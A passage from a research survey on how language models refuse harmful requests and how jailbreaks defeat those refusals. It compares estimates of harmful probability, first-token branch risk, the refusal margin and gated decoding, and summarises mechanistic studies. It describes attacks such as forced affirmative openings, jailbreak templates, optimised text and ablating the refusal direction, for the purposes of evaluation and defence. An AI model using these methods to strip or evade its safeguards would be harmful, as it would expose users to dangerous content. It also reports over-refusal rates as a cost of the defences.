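Here y runs over every sequence of L tokens. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 16 billion sequences of just two tokens, so nobody can compute the full sum. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) approximates it with a tree of likely continuations. Each step keeps the most probable next tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two tokens. After eight steps the tree has at most 256 continuations. A judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, labels each one, and the estimate is the sum of the probabilities of the harmful ones.

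A tree for the four-token example might look like this after two steps at temperature 1. The second-step probabilities and the labels are invented.

| Continuation | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" | 0.83 × 0.95 = 0.79 | safe |
| "I'd" | 0.83 × 0.03 = 0.02 | harmful |
| "Sure," | 0.11 × 0.80 = 0.09 | harmful |
| "Sure!" | 0.11 × 0.15 = 0.02 | harmful |
| Everything else | 0.08 | unknown |

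The harmful probability is 0.13. Because the discarded 0.08 could also lead to harm, the true value is between 0.13 and 0.21 if the labels are right. Covering 99% of the probability at each of eight steps would keep at least 92% of the total, but the two-token limit removes that guarantee. In the example, the first step keeps only 94%, and eight such steps would keep about 61%.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, first as plain requests and then in 18 jailbreak templates. For the templated versions, they took the highest value for each request across the templates.

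| Model | Greedy ASR, plain requests | Harmful probability, plain requests | Harmful probability, worst template | Requests with any harmful sampled answer, 18 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Under greedy decoding, the four models look equally safe on plain requests, but the harmful probability is about 50 times as high for Mistral as for the Qwen models. Qwen and Llama have almost the same harmful probability on plain requests but differ widely under the templates, so a low value on plain requests doesn't ensure robustness. The two Qwen models barely differ in either condition, although one has nearly five times as many parameters as the other.

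The last column can't distinguish the first three models because its criterion is easy to meet. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers per template for 30 of the requests, or 1,800 answers per request. Even if only one answer in 1,000 were harmful, the chance of finding at least one among 1,800 would be 83%.

They used the same samples to check the tree. For each combination of request and template, they compared the tree's harmful probability with the share of sampled answers that a different judge, the HarmBench classifier, labelled harmful. The rank correlation was 0.53 for Llama, 0.61 for Mistral, 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. The tree is useful for ranking prompts by risk, but a rank correlation can't show that a harmful probability of 0.2 means 20% of answers are harmful.

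The estimate calls for caution, partly because the continuations are only eight tokens long. Text that short rarely contains anything harmful, so the judge has to infer from an opening such as "Here are the steps you" whether the full answer would be harmful. The estimate is therefore closer to the probability of a compliant opening than to that of a harmful answer. Taking the highest of 18 values also favours templates where the judge's errors happen to raise the estimate.

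Mistral's greedy ASR of 0% is also surprising, because Kim and Kim found that the same version complied with most plain harmful requests. Differences in the requests or the judge may explain some of the gap. If Mistral often complies with such requests, its 0.211 partly reflects open compliance rather than risk behind a refusal.

### A risk for each first token

A different approach is to branch only at the first token and let the model finish each answer. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, define the branch risk of a first token v as the probability that an answer beginning with it is harmful:

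$$h_x(v) = P(\text{harmful} \mid x,\ \text{first token} = v)$$

To estimate it, they force the answer to begin with v, sample the rest 100 times and count the share that a judge labels harmful. They do this for the 100 most probable first tokens and summarise the results in two ways:

$$\text{weighted risk} = \sum_v \pi(v \mid x)\,h_x(v) \qquad \text{average risk} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_v h_x(v)$$

The weight π is the probability that the decoder picks v after the temperature and any top-p limit are applied, and K is the number of tokens tested. The weighted risk describes a particular decoding setup, while the average risk counts every tested opening equally, however unlikely it is.

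Suppose the four tokens in the earlier example have branch risks of 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 (also invented). Each token contributes its probability times its branch risk.

| First token | Branch risk | Contribution at T = 1 | Contribution at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.9 | 0.101 | 0.192 |
| Here | 0.8 | 0.033 | 0.103 |
| The | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| Weighted risk | | 0.14 | 0.31 |

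Greedy ASR is zero at both temperatures, because the decoder always picks "I" and no answer beginning with "I" is harmful. The average risk is 0.475 at both. Someone who samples ten answers has a 77% chance of getting at least one harmful answer at temperature 1 and a 98% chance at temperature 2. The example holds the branch risks fixed, but in a real model a higher temperature would also change them, because it would change how each answer continues.

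If the tested tokens include every one the decoder could pick, the weighted risk is the expected ASR under sampling. A researcher who needs only that number can get it with less work by sampling complete answers, but testing the tokens individually also shows which openings account for the risk.

### Risky openings behind safe ones

Zhou and Wang tested Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B on the JailbreakBench requests. They counted a plain request as safe-looking if none of the 100 continuations of the most probable first token was harmful. They then looked for other first tokens with a branch risk of at least 0.5.

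| Model | Safe-looking requests (of 100) | Of these, with a risky branch in the top 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64 | 34 (53.1%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94 | 64 (68.1%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87 | 30 (34.5%) |

A branch with no harmful answers out of 100 could still produce them up to about 3% of the time, so some openings that look safe may not be entirely safe.

These percentages don't measure how often a user would see a harmful answer, because a risky token ranked 80th may have almost no probability. For Gemma 4 on plain requests, the mean branch risk of the top token was 0.0351, and the weighted risk over all tested tokens was 0.0354. Including the other 99 tokens made almost no difference at the temperature of 0.8 that Zhou and Wang used. The average risk was about four times as high, at 0.1424. The hidden branches would matter more at a higher temperature, or if a jailbreak or forced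 opening made one of them likely.

Zhou and Wang also used the branch risks to test whether a decoder could avoid harm by choosing a different opening. They lowered each first-token logit by 32 times its estimated branch risk. At a temperature of 0.8, a risk of 0.1 makes a token about 55 times less likely relative to a token with no risk. Over nine kinds of jailbreak, this reduced the mean weighted risk from 0.468 to 0.234 for Gemma 3, from 0.234 to 0.119 for Gemma 4 and from 0.079 to 0.010 for Qwen3.8.

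The reduction was smallest where few candidate first tokens were safe. Under the most effective jailbreak for each request, about 93% of Gemma 3's candidate tokens were risky, compared with 40% of Qwen3.8's. Zhou and Wang present the adjustment as a diagnostic rather than a practical defence, because estimating the risks required 16 continuations for each of 100 tokens.

All three models are above the small range. The method works on any model whose first-token logits can be read, and a 3-billion-parameter model needs roughly a tenth of the computation per token of a 31-billion-parameter one. The percentages may differ in small models, since they depend on each model's training and on how much probability it puts on its most likely token. The general finding probably still holds, because forced openings have turned refusals into harmful answers in many models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.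 However, a very small model may write nonsense after an unlikely first token, which would lower the branch risk without making the model more likely to refuse.

### Three ways a jailbreak changes the opening

When a jailbreak succeeds, the most probable first token usually leads to harm. Zhou and Wang looked up that token among the top 100 for the plain version of the same request and sorted the cases into three groups:

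- **Existing risk:** the token was among the top 100 and already risky. "Sure" might be an unlikely but risky opening for the plain request and become the most likely one under the jailbreak.
- **Activated risk:** the token was among the top 100 but had a branch risk below 0.5. The same word becomes risky only in the context of the jailbreak.
- **Replacement:** the token wasn't among the top 100 at all, as might happen when the prompt dictates an unusual format.

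| Model | Cases with a risky top token | Existing risk | Activated risk | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 416 | 18.8% | 38.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 209 | 13.4% | 11.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 10.4% | 56.7% | 32.8% |

Existing risk was the least or nearly the least common explanation in every model. This is a problem for measures that rely on a fixed list of affirmative tokens, because the list can't show that a familiar word has become risky and may not include a replacement token. The same problem exists in small models, where Kumar and Ahuja found refusals and successful jailbreak answers that begin with the same word.

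The mix of groups also depends on which jailbreaks the researchers chose, and Qwen3.8's percentages come from only 67 cases. The sorting doesn't identify causes either, because a token in the first group may have become more likely under the jailbreak or may already have been the top choice without it.

### Following the margin through an answer

Both estimates so far describe answers the model could have given. Park and colleagues instead follow a single answer as the model writes it, computing the compliance–refusal margin (the mean compliance logit minus the mean refusal logit) at every step. They tested four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against three kinds of jailbreak: a multi-turn conversation, optimised text added to the prompt, and a template that sets up a fictional scenario. They used 60 JailbreakBench requests and greedy decoding for each of the 12 combinations, giving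 720 answers.

The table shows how well different readings separated successful attacks from failed ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Reading | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Margin before the first token | 0.680 |
| Mean margin over the first three tokens | 0.723 |
| Mean margin over the first five tokens | 0.771 |
| First step at which the margin is negative | 0.784 |
| Mean margin over the whole answer | 0.758 |
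| Search for refusal phrases in the whole answer | 0.748 |

The mean over five tokens predicts the outcome much better than the first-token margin alone, and slightly better than a phrase search, which needs the complete answer. Its AUROC varies widely across the 12 combinations of model and attack, from 0.52 for Qwen2.5-7B under the multi-turn attack to 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B with optimised text, where only 5 of 60 attacks succeeded. The average over the combinations is 0.717, so some of the pooled 0.771 reflects differences between models and attacks, not between answers within a combination.

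Failed attacks often show a recovery. In 40.0% of them, the margin started positive but averaged below zero over the answer, compared with 7.7% of successful attacks. For one question to Mistral-7B, the margin first turned negative at the fifth token in a failed attack and at the 42nd in a successful one. A positive average doesn't prove that an attack worked, because half of the failed attacks also had a positive average.

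Attacks with similar success rates can also differ in when the shift towards compliance appears. The fictional-scenario template succeeded 55.0% of the time on Llama and 58.3% on Qwen. Park and colleagues compare models on a rescaled margin, with 0 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. Successful attacks on Llama were at 0.35 before the first token and 0.84 during the answer, while those on Qwen were at 0.14 and 0.31. Much of the shift on Llama appeared only after the model had started writing.

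Neither the Qwen values nor those for its other two attacks were reliably different from zero. The word lists may suit Qwen badly. As a check, Park and colleagues compared the margin with movement along the refusal direction in each model's activations. The two agreed closely on Llama, but on Qwen they did not have the expected relationship for two of the three attacks.

The scale can also exaggerate a difference. Optimised text on Mistral and the fictional scenario on Llama had similar success rates (56.7% and 55.0%), but their positions during the answer were −0.17 and 0.84. For the attack on Mistral, the harmless prompts had a lower average margin than the harmful ones, which reverses the scale, so −0.17 also represents a shift towards compliance.

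### Stopping an answer early

Park and colleagues turned the timing into a simple rule: if the margin doesn't fall below zero within the first five tokens, the software stops the answer and substitutes a standard refusal. The overall ASR fell from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect depended heavily on the type of attack. These are the averages over the four models:

| Type of attack | ASR without the rule | ASR with the rule |
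|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn conversation | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Optimised text | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Fictional scenario | 57.9% | 3.3% |

The rule stopped no successful multi-turn attacks on any model. It also did little against optimised text on Mistral, where the attack success rate fell from 56.7% to 53.3%.

The rule's false-alarm rate was 0% on plain harmless questions and 46.0% on harmless questions in the same format as the attacks. The 0% rate is unexpected because a helpful answer should keep the margin positive and trigger the rule. The margin must have dipped below zero within five tokens in all the answers to plain questions, although they were not refusals. This is further evidence that a margin of zero doesn't separate refusal from compliance, so the rule could behave differently with another word list or style of answer.

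A stricter version stops an answer only if the margin before the first token was also below 6.3. This lowered false alarms on the attack-formatted questions to 12.6%, but reduced the ASR by only 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5. The extra condition eliminated false alarms for Gemma and Qwen and cut them to 6.1% for Llama, while Mistral's stayed at 44.4%. A threshold in raw logits is unlikely to suit every model family.

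### Keeping greedy refusals when sampling

If a model refuses under greedy decoding but sometimes complies when sampled, the software can check the greedy answer first. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* does this without generating the whole greedy answer for every prompt:

1. The model begins a greedy answer, and after each token the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings.
2. As soon as the text no longer fits any of them, the software discards it and samples an answer from the original prompt as usual.
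3. If the text continues to fit, the model finishes the greedy refusal and the user receives that.

Because the software discards the greedy text before sampling, prompts that pass the check get answers from exactly the same distribution as before.

The researchers tested Gemma 4 E2B, which has 2.3 billion effective parameters, on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. It refused 1,313 of them under greedy decoding. For each of these, they sampled ten answers and counted the prompts for which at least one was coherent and not a refusal:

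| Temperature | Ordinary sampling | With the refusal check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| 1.5 | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| 2.0 | 20.3% | 4.7% |

The first column is direct evidence of a gap between greedy and sampled refusals in a current small model, both at the temperature Google DeepMind recommends and at higher ones. The gap seems to be concentrated in a minority of prompts. At temperature 1, about 2.9% of samples failed to preserve the refusal. If every prompt had the same 2.9% chance per sample, about 26% of prompts would have failed at least once in ten tries, well above the 10.5% observed. The 10.5% excludes failed samples that were degenerate text, so the failures may be less concentrated than this comparison suggests.

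The check needed an average of 2.9 extra tokens on prompts that the model didn't refuse, and the typical response took about 2% longer. Generating a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled the time. These timings come from a high-end graphics card, so the delay on a phone could differ.

The remaining failures occur when the detector misses a refusal and the software samples an answer as usual. The method also preserves false refusals. At temperature 2, Gemma answered 79.3% of the harmless XSTest prompts with ordinary sampling and 75.9% with the check. The check adds no protection when the greedy answer already complies, as it may under a successful jailbreak, and anyone who controls the decoding can switch the check off.

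### What each estimate costs and assumes

The methods rest on different assumptions, and their costs differ by several orders of magnitude.

| Method | Main assumption | Work for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful probability (Kapoor and colleagues) | A few likely continuations, eight tokens long, reveal the outcome | Up to 255 next-token predictions and 256 judgments |
| Branch risk (Zhou and Wang) | The top 100 first tokens include those the decoder would pick | Up to 10,000 answers of up to 384 tokens, each with a judgment |
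| Margin over time (Park and colleagues) | The word lists suit the model, and all logits are available | One answer, with no judge |
| Refusal check (*Refusal-Gated Decoding*) | The model refuses with recognisable openings | A few greedy tokens, with no judge |

Sampling 100 ordinary answers is a useful alternative when the risk is fairly high. For a true risk of 0.14, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. But for a risk of 0.002, 100 samples would contain no harmful answer 82% of the time. A tree can detect such small probabilities with less computation if it keeps the relevant branches. The margin takes by far the least computation. Park and colleagues needed less than an hour on one consumer graphics card for their main runs, but the margin is a score and can't be read as the probability of a harmful answer.

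The first two estimates depend directly on a judge model. Zhou and Wang's judge counts any attempt to comply as harmful, even a vague or wrong answer. This prevents weak models from scoring as safer because their answers are poor, but it makes branch risk a measure of attempted compliance more than of danger. The judge is also a version of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the three models under test. Kapoor and colleagues likewise used Qwen2.5-7B both as a target and as the judge of the tree. Neither study includes a comparison that would show whether a model judges its own answers more leniently.

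The choice of judge can change the results substantially. On the same 720 answers, Park and colleagues obtained an ASR of 39.6% with Llama Guard 3, 33.3% with the HarmBench classifier and 42.9% with GPT-4o. The AUROC of the first five tokens also varied, from 0.752 to 0.820.

Two of the researchers labelled 240 answers by hand, deliberately including many on which the judges disagreed. They classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly compliant. On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 78% of the time, Llama Guard's 77% and the HarmBench classifier's 67%. Agreement on ordinary answers should be higher, since the sample was unusually difficult. Even so, a few judging errors could easily account for the difference between Llama's 0.002 and Qwen's 0.004. Mistral's 0.211 is too large to explain that way unless the judge made the same mistake repeatedly.

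## Interventions inside the model

First-token probabilities show how a model is likely to begin an answer, but not what inside the model produces that opening. To find out, researchers change the model's internal activations while it runs and check whether its answers change. The results confirm that the opening matters, but some indicate that the decision whether to refuse is made over several tokens rather than at the first.

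### The refusal direction

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activation. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each list. Such a list is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern of change across the numbers. The dot product measures how far an activation h extends along a direction r of length 1:

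$$s = h \cdot r = \sum_i h_i r_i$$

Arditi and colleagues found a direction along which activations for harmful and harmless instructions differ in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing this refusal direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal.

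### More than one direction

Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and the first Qwen-7B chat model. These included refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

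Adding any one of the 11 directions still made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. One led the model to stress that it isn't human, another to say briefly that it didn't understand, and others to warn about harm or the law.

Removing a direction had less uniform results. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and category, more than half of the refusals in a mixed test set remained after one category's direction was removed. This is likely because several partly separate signals can each trigger a refusal. Strengthening any one of them would then be enough to make the model refuse, but weakening one would leave the others in place.

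Other studies find that refusal has more than one dimension. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that a single direction is insufficient in larger models. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), false refusals vary along more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests, and their average direction only partly overlaps with the usual refusal direction. A correction to the usual direction may therefore miss many false refusals.

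The training data may determine how many dimensions a model uses to represent refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links uniform first tokens in refusal examples to a nearly one-dimensional representation, which is easier to disable. Varied openings can make the representation broader and more robust. But varied refusal sentences may also make some models less safe on plain requests, as Kim and Kim found in two of their four models.

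A model may also represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Forced openings are a simple way to study this separation because they leave the prompt unchanged.

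### Harm recognised but not refused

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on the last prompt token to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Kwon then forced four small chat models to start their answers with a short affirmative phrase.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Refusals, plain requests | Refusals, forced opening | Mean harm score when the model complied |
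|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.996 | 100% | 3% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.000 | 98% | 5% | 0.98 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.990 | 63% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.998 | 100% | 0% | 0.91 |

The probe reads the prompt before the answer begins, so a forced opening can't change its score. The last column shows that the models complied despite recognising the harm. The requests Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with scored 0.98 on average, about the same as the plain requests it refused (0.97), while harmless prompts scored 0.06.

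The probe doesn't rely only on alarming words. It gave the harmless XSTest prompts an average score of 0.21 and the unsafe ones 0.49. But 0.49 is far below the 0.97 it gave AdvBench requests, so the probe also depends partly on the style of the prompts it was trained on. Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals also depend little on alarming words, since it refused every AdvBench request in the test, with or without them.

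### Restoring refusal at different positions

Kwon next tested whether strengthening the harm signal during the answer would bring refusal back. He kept the forced opening in place and added the harm direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations at one layer. The answer was 22 tokens long, made up of four forced tokens and 18 that the model generated. These are the results for 100 harmful requests:

| Where the harm signal was added | Refusals |
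|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| First token only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole answer | 41% |
| Whole answer, at half strength | 0% |

Applying the signal to the first half of the answer was as effective as applying it throughout, while applying it to the second half had almost no effect even at double strength. Where the signal was applied therefore mattered more than its total amount, although it also had to be strong enough at each token.

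In a further test, adding the signal to only the first third of the answer was as effective as adding it to the whole answer. That third is about seven of the 22 tokens and covers the forced opening and the first three generated tokens. Adding the signal only to generated tokens restored refusal at most 3% of the time, so it had to be added to the forced tokens too.

The controls separate the effect of the harm signal from the effect of disturbing the model. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with a typical one from harmful prompts brought refusal back to 100%, but so did a typical activation from harmless prompts, so this result is not evidence that the harm signal restores refusal. In a stricter test, adding only the harm direction restored refusal in 48% of cases in one run, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same strength. The random directions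 ranged from 0% to 60%, so a single one would have been a poor control.

The harm direction still restores refusal imperfectly. When Kwon added it to the prompt as well as the answer, refusals of harmful requests rose to 58%, but the model also refused 40% of harmless requests, up from 12% when it was added only to the answer. Sampling at temperature 0.7 instead of greedy decoding cut restoration from 50% to 21%.

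Kwon got better results with a fuller signal, the average difference between the model's activations when it was refusing and when it was complying after a forced opening. He added this difference to the start of answers to 100 new requests. Refusals rose to 13% with the first token alone, 74% with the first half of the answer and 78% with the whole answer. A random change of the same size restored no refusals. False refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. Phi-3-mini showed the same pattern, with 4% for the first token and 69% for the first half.

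### Why a forced opening keeps its hold

Attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions, can carry information from the forced tokens to every later step. Kwon blocked attention to these tokens for the first nine generation steps. Refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. When Kwon instead blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, the refusal rate was 1%. Blocking attention to the forced tokens later in the answer had no effect.

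In the same experiment on the base models, blocking attention to the forced opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 68% to 30% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The control left it at 64% and 66%. This suggests that a forced opening does not work by suppressing a refusal mechanism learned in safety tuning, since blocking attention to the opening should then have made little difference in the base models.

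The opening's influence therefore seems to come mostly from any language model's tendency to continue the preceding text, which is close to what Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. Safety tuning affects what happens when that influence weakens. The share of the freed probability that went to refusal tokens was about eight times as large in the chat model as in the base model.

Restoring the signal at the first position recovered 9% or 13% of refusals, but it should have recovered most of them if that position alone determined the outcome. The results still fit the broader claim by Qi and colleagues that safety tuning acts on the first few tokens, since half of a 22-token answer is only 11 tokens.

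They also concern a special situation in which the affirmative words stayed in the answer throughout and the added signal had to overcome them. When a model chooses its own opening, a change at the first token could have a much larger effect, because it can change the words that all later tokens build on.

The evidence is more limited for models above 4 billion parameters. The forced opening still reduced refusals from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. Blocking attention reduced harmful content in the 7-billion-parameter chat model but didn't clearly restore refusals.

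### A drop at the first token of reasoning

Evidence from models that reason before answering suggests that the first token is more decisive. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared each of three R1-distilled models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with an ordinary chat model from the same family, using refusal directions taken from the chat model. They measured the refusal signal at a token by taking the dot product of the activation and the refusal direction at every layer and averaging the results.

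While processing harmful requests, the reasoning and chat models had partly similar signals. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models. The gap widened in all three pairs, though much less at 7 billion parameters than at 8 or 14 billion.

The first word of the reasoning explains part of this drop. The vast majority of answers from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. In the last layers, these words rose towards the top of the predictions while "I" and "Sorry" fell, whether or not the model refused. The 8-billion-parameter model's signal also dropped on harmless prompts, so the drop isn't specific to harmful requests.

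Yang and colleagues tested whether the start of the reasoning affects safety by forcing it to begin with the single token "Safety". On the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, the attack success rate fell from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Longer safety phrases, of up to eight tokens, were not consistently better. Strengthening the refusal direction only at the first token reduced the rates to 15.0% and 7.4%.

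The comparison included only safety-related phrases. Replacing "Okay" with a neutral word would show how much of the gain came from the meaning of "Safety" and how much from changing the usual start of the reasoning.

### The cost of a learned safety token

Yang and colleagues then trained a special token to do the same job better. They started from the model's internal representation of "Safety" and adjusted only that representation, using 1,000 examples. The software inserts the token at the start of every answer. The table gives the results without and with it:

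| Test | R1-distilled 7B | R1-distilled 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, StrongREJECT | 49.2% → 4.8% | 37.3% → 2.2% | 5.8% → 0.0% |
| ASR, optimised text in the prompt | 64.5% → 16.0% | 62.0% → 25.3% | 43.5% → 8.3% |
| ASR, WildJailbreak | 52.7% → 24.9% | 50.8% → 23.2% | 39.8% → 16.4% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 13.2% → 37.2% | 5.2% → 11.6% | 1.6% → 11.2% |

The token nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests but was much weaker against jailbreaks. About a quarter of the WildJailbreak prompts still succeeded on the two distilled models. The researchers suggest that such prompts interfere with an earlier step, the model's recognition of harm. The token helps the model act on harm it has recognised, so it can't help much if recognition fails.

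False refusals more than doubled in all three models. STAR-1 is a method that retrains all the weights on about 1,000 safety examples. On the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, it cut the attack success rate for optimised text to 3.8% but raised false refusals to 25.2%.

The token's position mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained an equivalent token for the front of the prompt, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 64.9% for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model and 41.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one, both higher than with no token. This supports the view that the start of the answer is an effective place to intervene.

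### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies' results seem to differ most for changes at the first token. Kwon recovered few refusals this way, while Yang and colleagues prevented most of the harmful answers. In Kwon's study, the output had to continue an affirmative opening that was already in place. Yang and colleagues' reasoning models had no such opening when the researchers strengthened the refusal direction, so a change at the first token could redirect everything that followed.

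The interventions also differed in strength. Kwon added one direction at one layer with a fixed strength. Yang and colleagues acted on every layer and trained a small network to choose the strength. Their models could then write a long assessment of the request before answering, which gives a small early change more chance to affect the answer.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. One counted refusal phrases and the other counted unsafe answers, so an evasive but harmless reply would count as a failure to restore refusal in the first and as a success in the second.

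Both sets of results are therefore compatible with the first token strongly influencing the next few, and the model becoming harder to redirect as those tokens accumulate. They conflict only with the stronger claim that the first token always determines the outcome. A direct test would be to apply Kwon's position-by-position comparison to the reasoning models, with and without a forced affirmative opening.

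### Predicting a refusal and causing one

A direction that predicts refusal well doesn't necessarily produce it effectively. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examined this with factual questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. The refusals were admissions of ignorance, such as answers beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff", not refusals of harmful requests. Kazei didn't test whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction.

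Three methods each produced a different direction in Qwen3-1.7B's activations. The first was a probe that separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers, the second was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler features, and the third was direct optimisation for refusal openings. The directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but pushing the activations moderately along any one of them made most wrong answers begin like refusals.

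Simple geometry explains how such different directions can have the same effect. Logits are a linear function of the final activation, apart from a normalisation step. Let d be the difference between the output weights of a refusal token and a rival token. A push of length α along a direction at an angle θ to d changes their logit difference by

$$\alpha\,\lVert d \rVert \cos\theta$$

A push at 60 degrees to d must be twice as long as a push along d to have the same effect. A probe can use any pattern that accompanies refusal, including patterns with little influence on the next token. In Kazei's experiments, the optimised direction needed the smallest push and the probe direction the largest.

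Changing the first token was also much easier than changing the answer. The table shows the results of pushing Qwen3-1.7B's activations along the probe direction on 30 questions it originally answered wrongly. Kazei gives the size of the push relative to the average length of the activation.

| Size of push | Refusal-like first token | Full answer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
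| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

Forcing the answer to begin with a refusal opening, without changing the activations, also led to refusals about a third of the time. Pushing the activations therefore seems to have worked only by changing the first token, after which the model continued as usual. In many cases, the model opened with "As of" and a date, then answered anyway.

Steering Qwen strongly away from refusal turned most of its refusals into wrong answers, but 93% of the answers that were originally correct stayed correct. This suggests that the steering direction controlled whether the model attempted an answer rather than its underlying knowledge.

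Moderate pushes turned 30% to 40% of Gemma 2 2B's wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Llama 3.2 3B already refused 97.5% of the recent-event questions that it didn't answer correctly, so only 12 wrong answers remained, too few for a clear test.

### Why asking for a letter suppresses refusal

The expected answer format can also keep a model from opening with a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared open-ended WMDP questions with their original multiple-choice versions, focusing on questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused in most open-ended trials but answered correctly as multiple choice. When the prompt contained only the question and options, the refusal token had a probability of about 0.5. Adding an instruction to give just a letter lowered that probability to about 0.05 and raised the correct letter's probability to about 0.75.

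Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice, without demanding a letter, left the refusal probability between 0.34 and 0.52. The effect was the same for three wordings of the instruction, in either the system prompt or the user's message. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly.

Part of this drop could occur because probabilities add up to 1 and the instruction makes letters more likely, leaving less for other tokens, but the activations suggest that this is not the only cause. At layer 11 of Llama, activations for open-ended versions of often-refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions and 0.03 for harmless prompts. This difference appeared before layers 15 to 18, where the probability of the correct letter rose steeply.

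The researchers also disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal probability rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The chosen heads therefore help suppress refusal, but disabling them recovered less than a tenth of the refusal probability seen without the letter instruction. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the equivalent heads did not bring refusal back.

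Multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP was about the same for questions the models often refused and questions they never refused. The score therefore measures what a model knows but is little help in predicting whether the model would refuse to explain the same material.

### Changing the form of a refusal

A large change in first-token logits doesn't always make a model comply. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) looked for units in Qwen3-4B that push the first token towards refusal. They identified 50, all in the last fifth of the network. These make up 0.014% of the units in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

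Disabling these 50 units reduced the average refusal–affirmation logit gap by 57% on 200 new harmful prompts. Disabling 50 random units in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying the original units' activity from harmful prompts to harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested.

The answer changed form on 80% of the 520 AdvBench requests. In 57% of all cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Another 18% of answers became unclear or hedged. Only three answers (0.6%) gave harmful help, and all three included disclaimers. The logit gap alone would have made the model seem much less safe.

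Liu and colleagues report another result in the same paper that seems to contradict this. On the 16 prompts used to find the units, 12 of 14 refusals turned into compliance. They counted these from answers of at most 60 tokens and don't explain the discrepancy. If they counted warnings and hedged replies as compliance in this test, the result would roughly agree with the AdvBench results.

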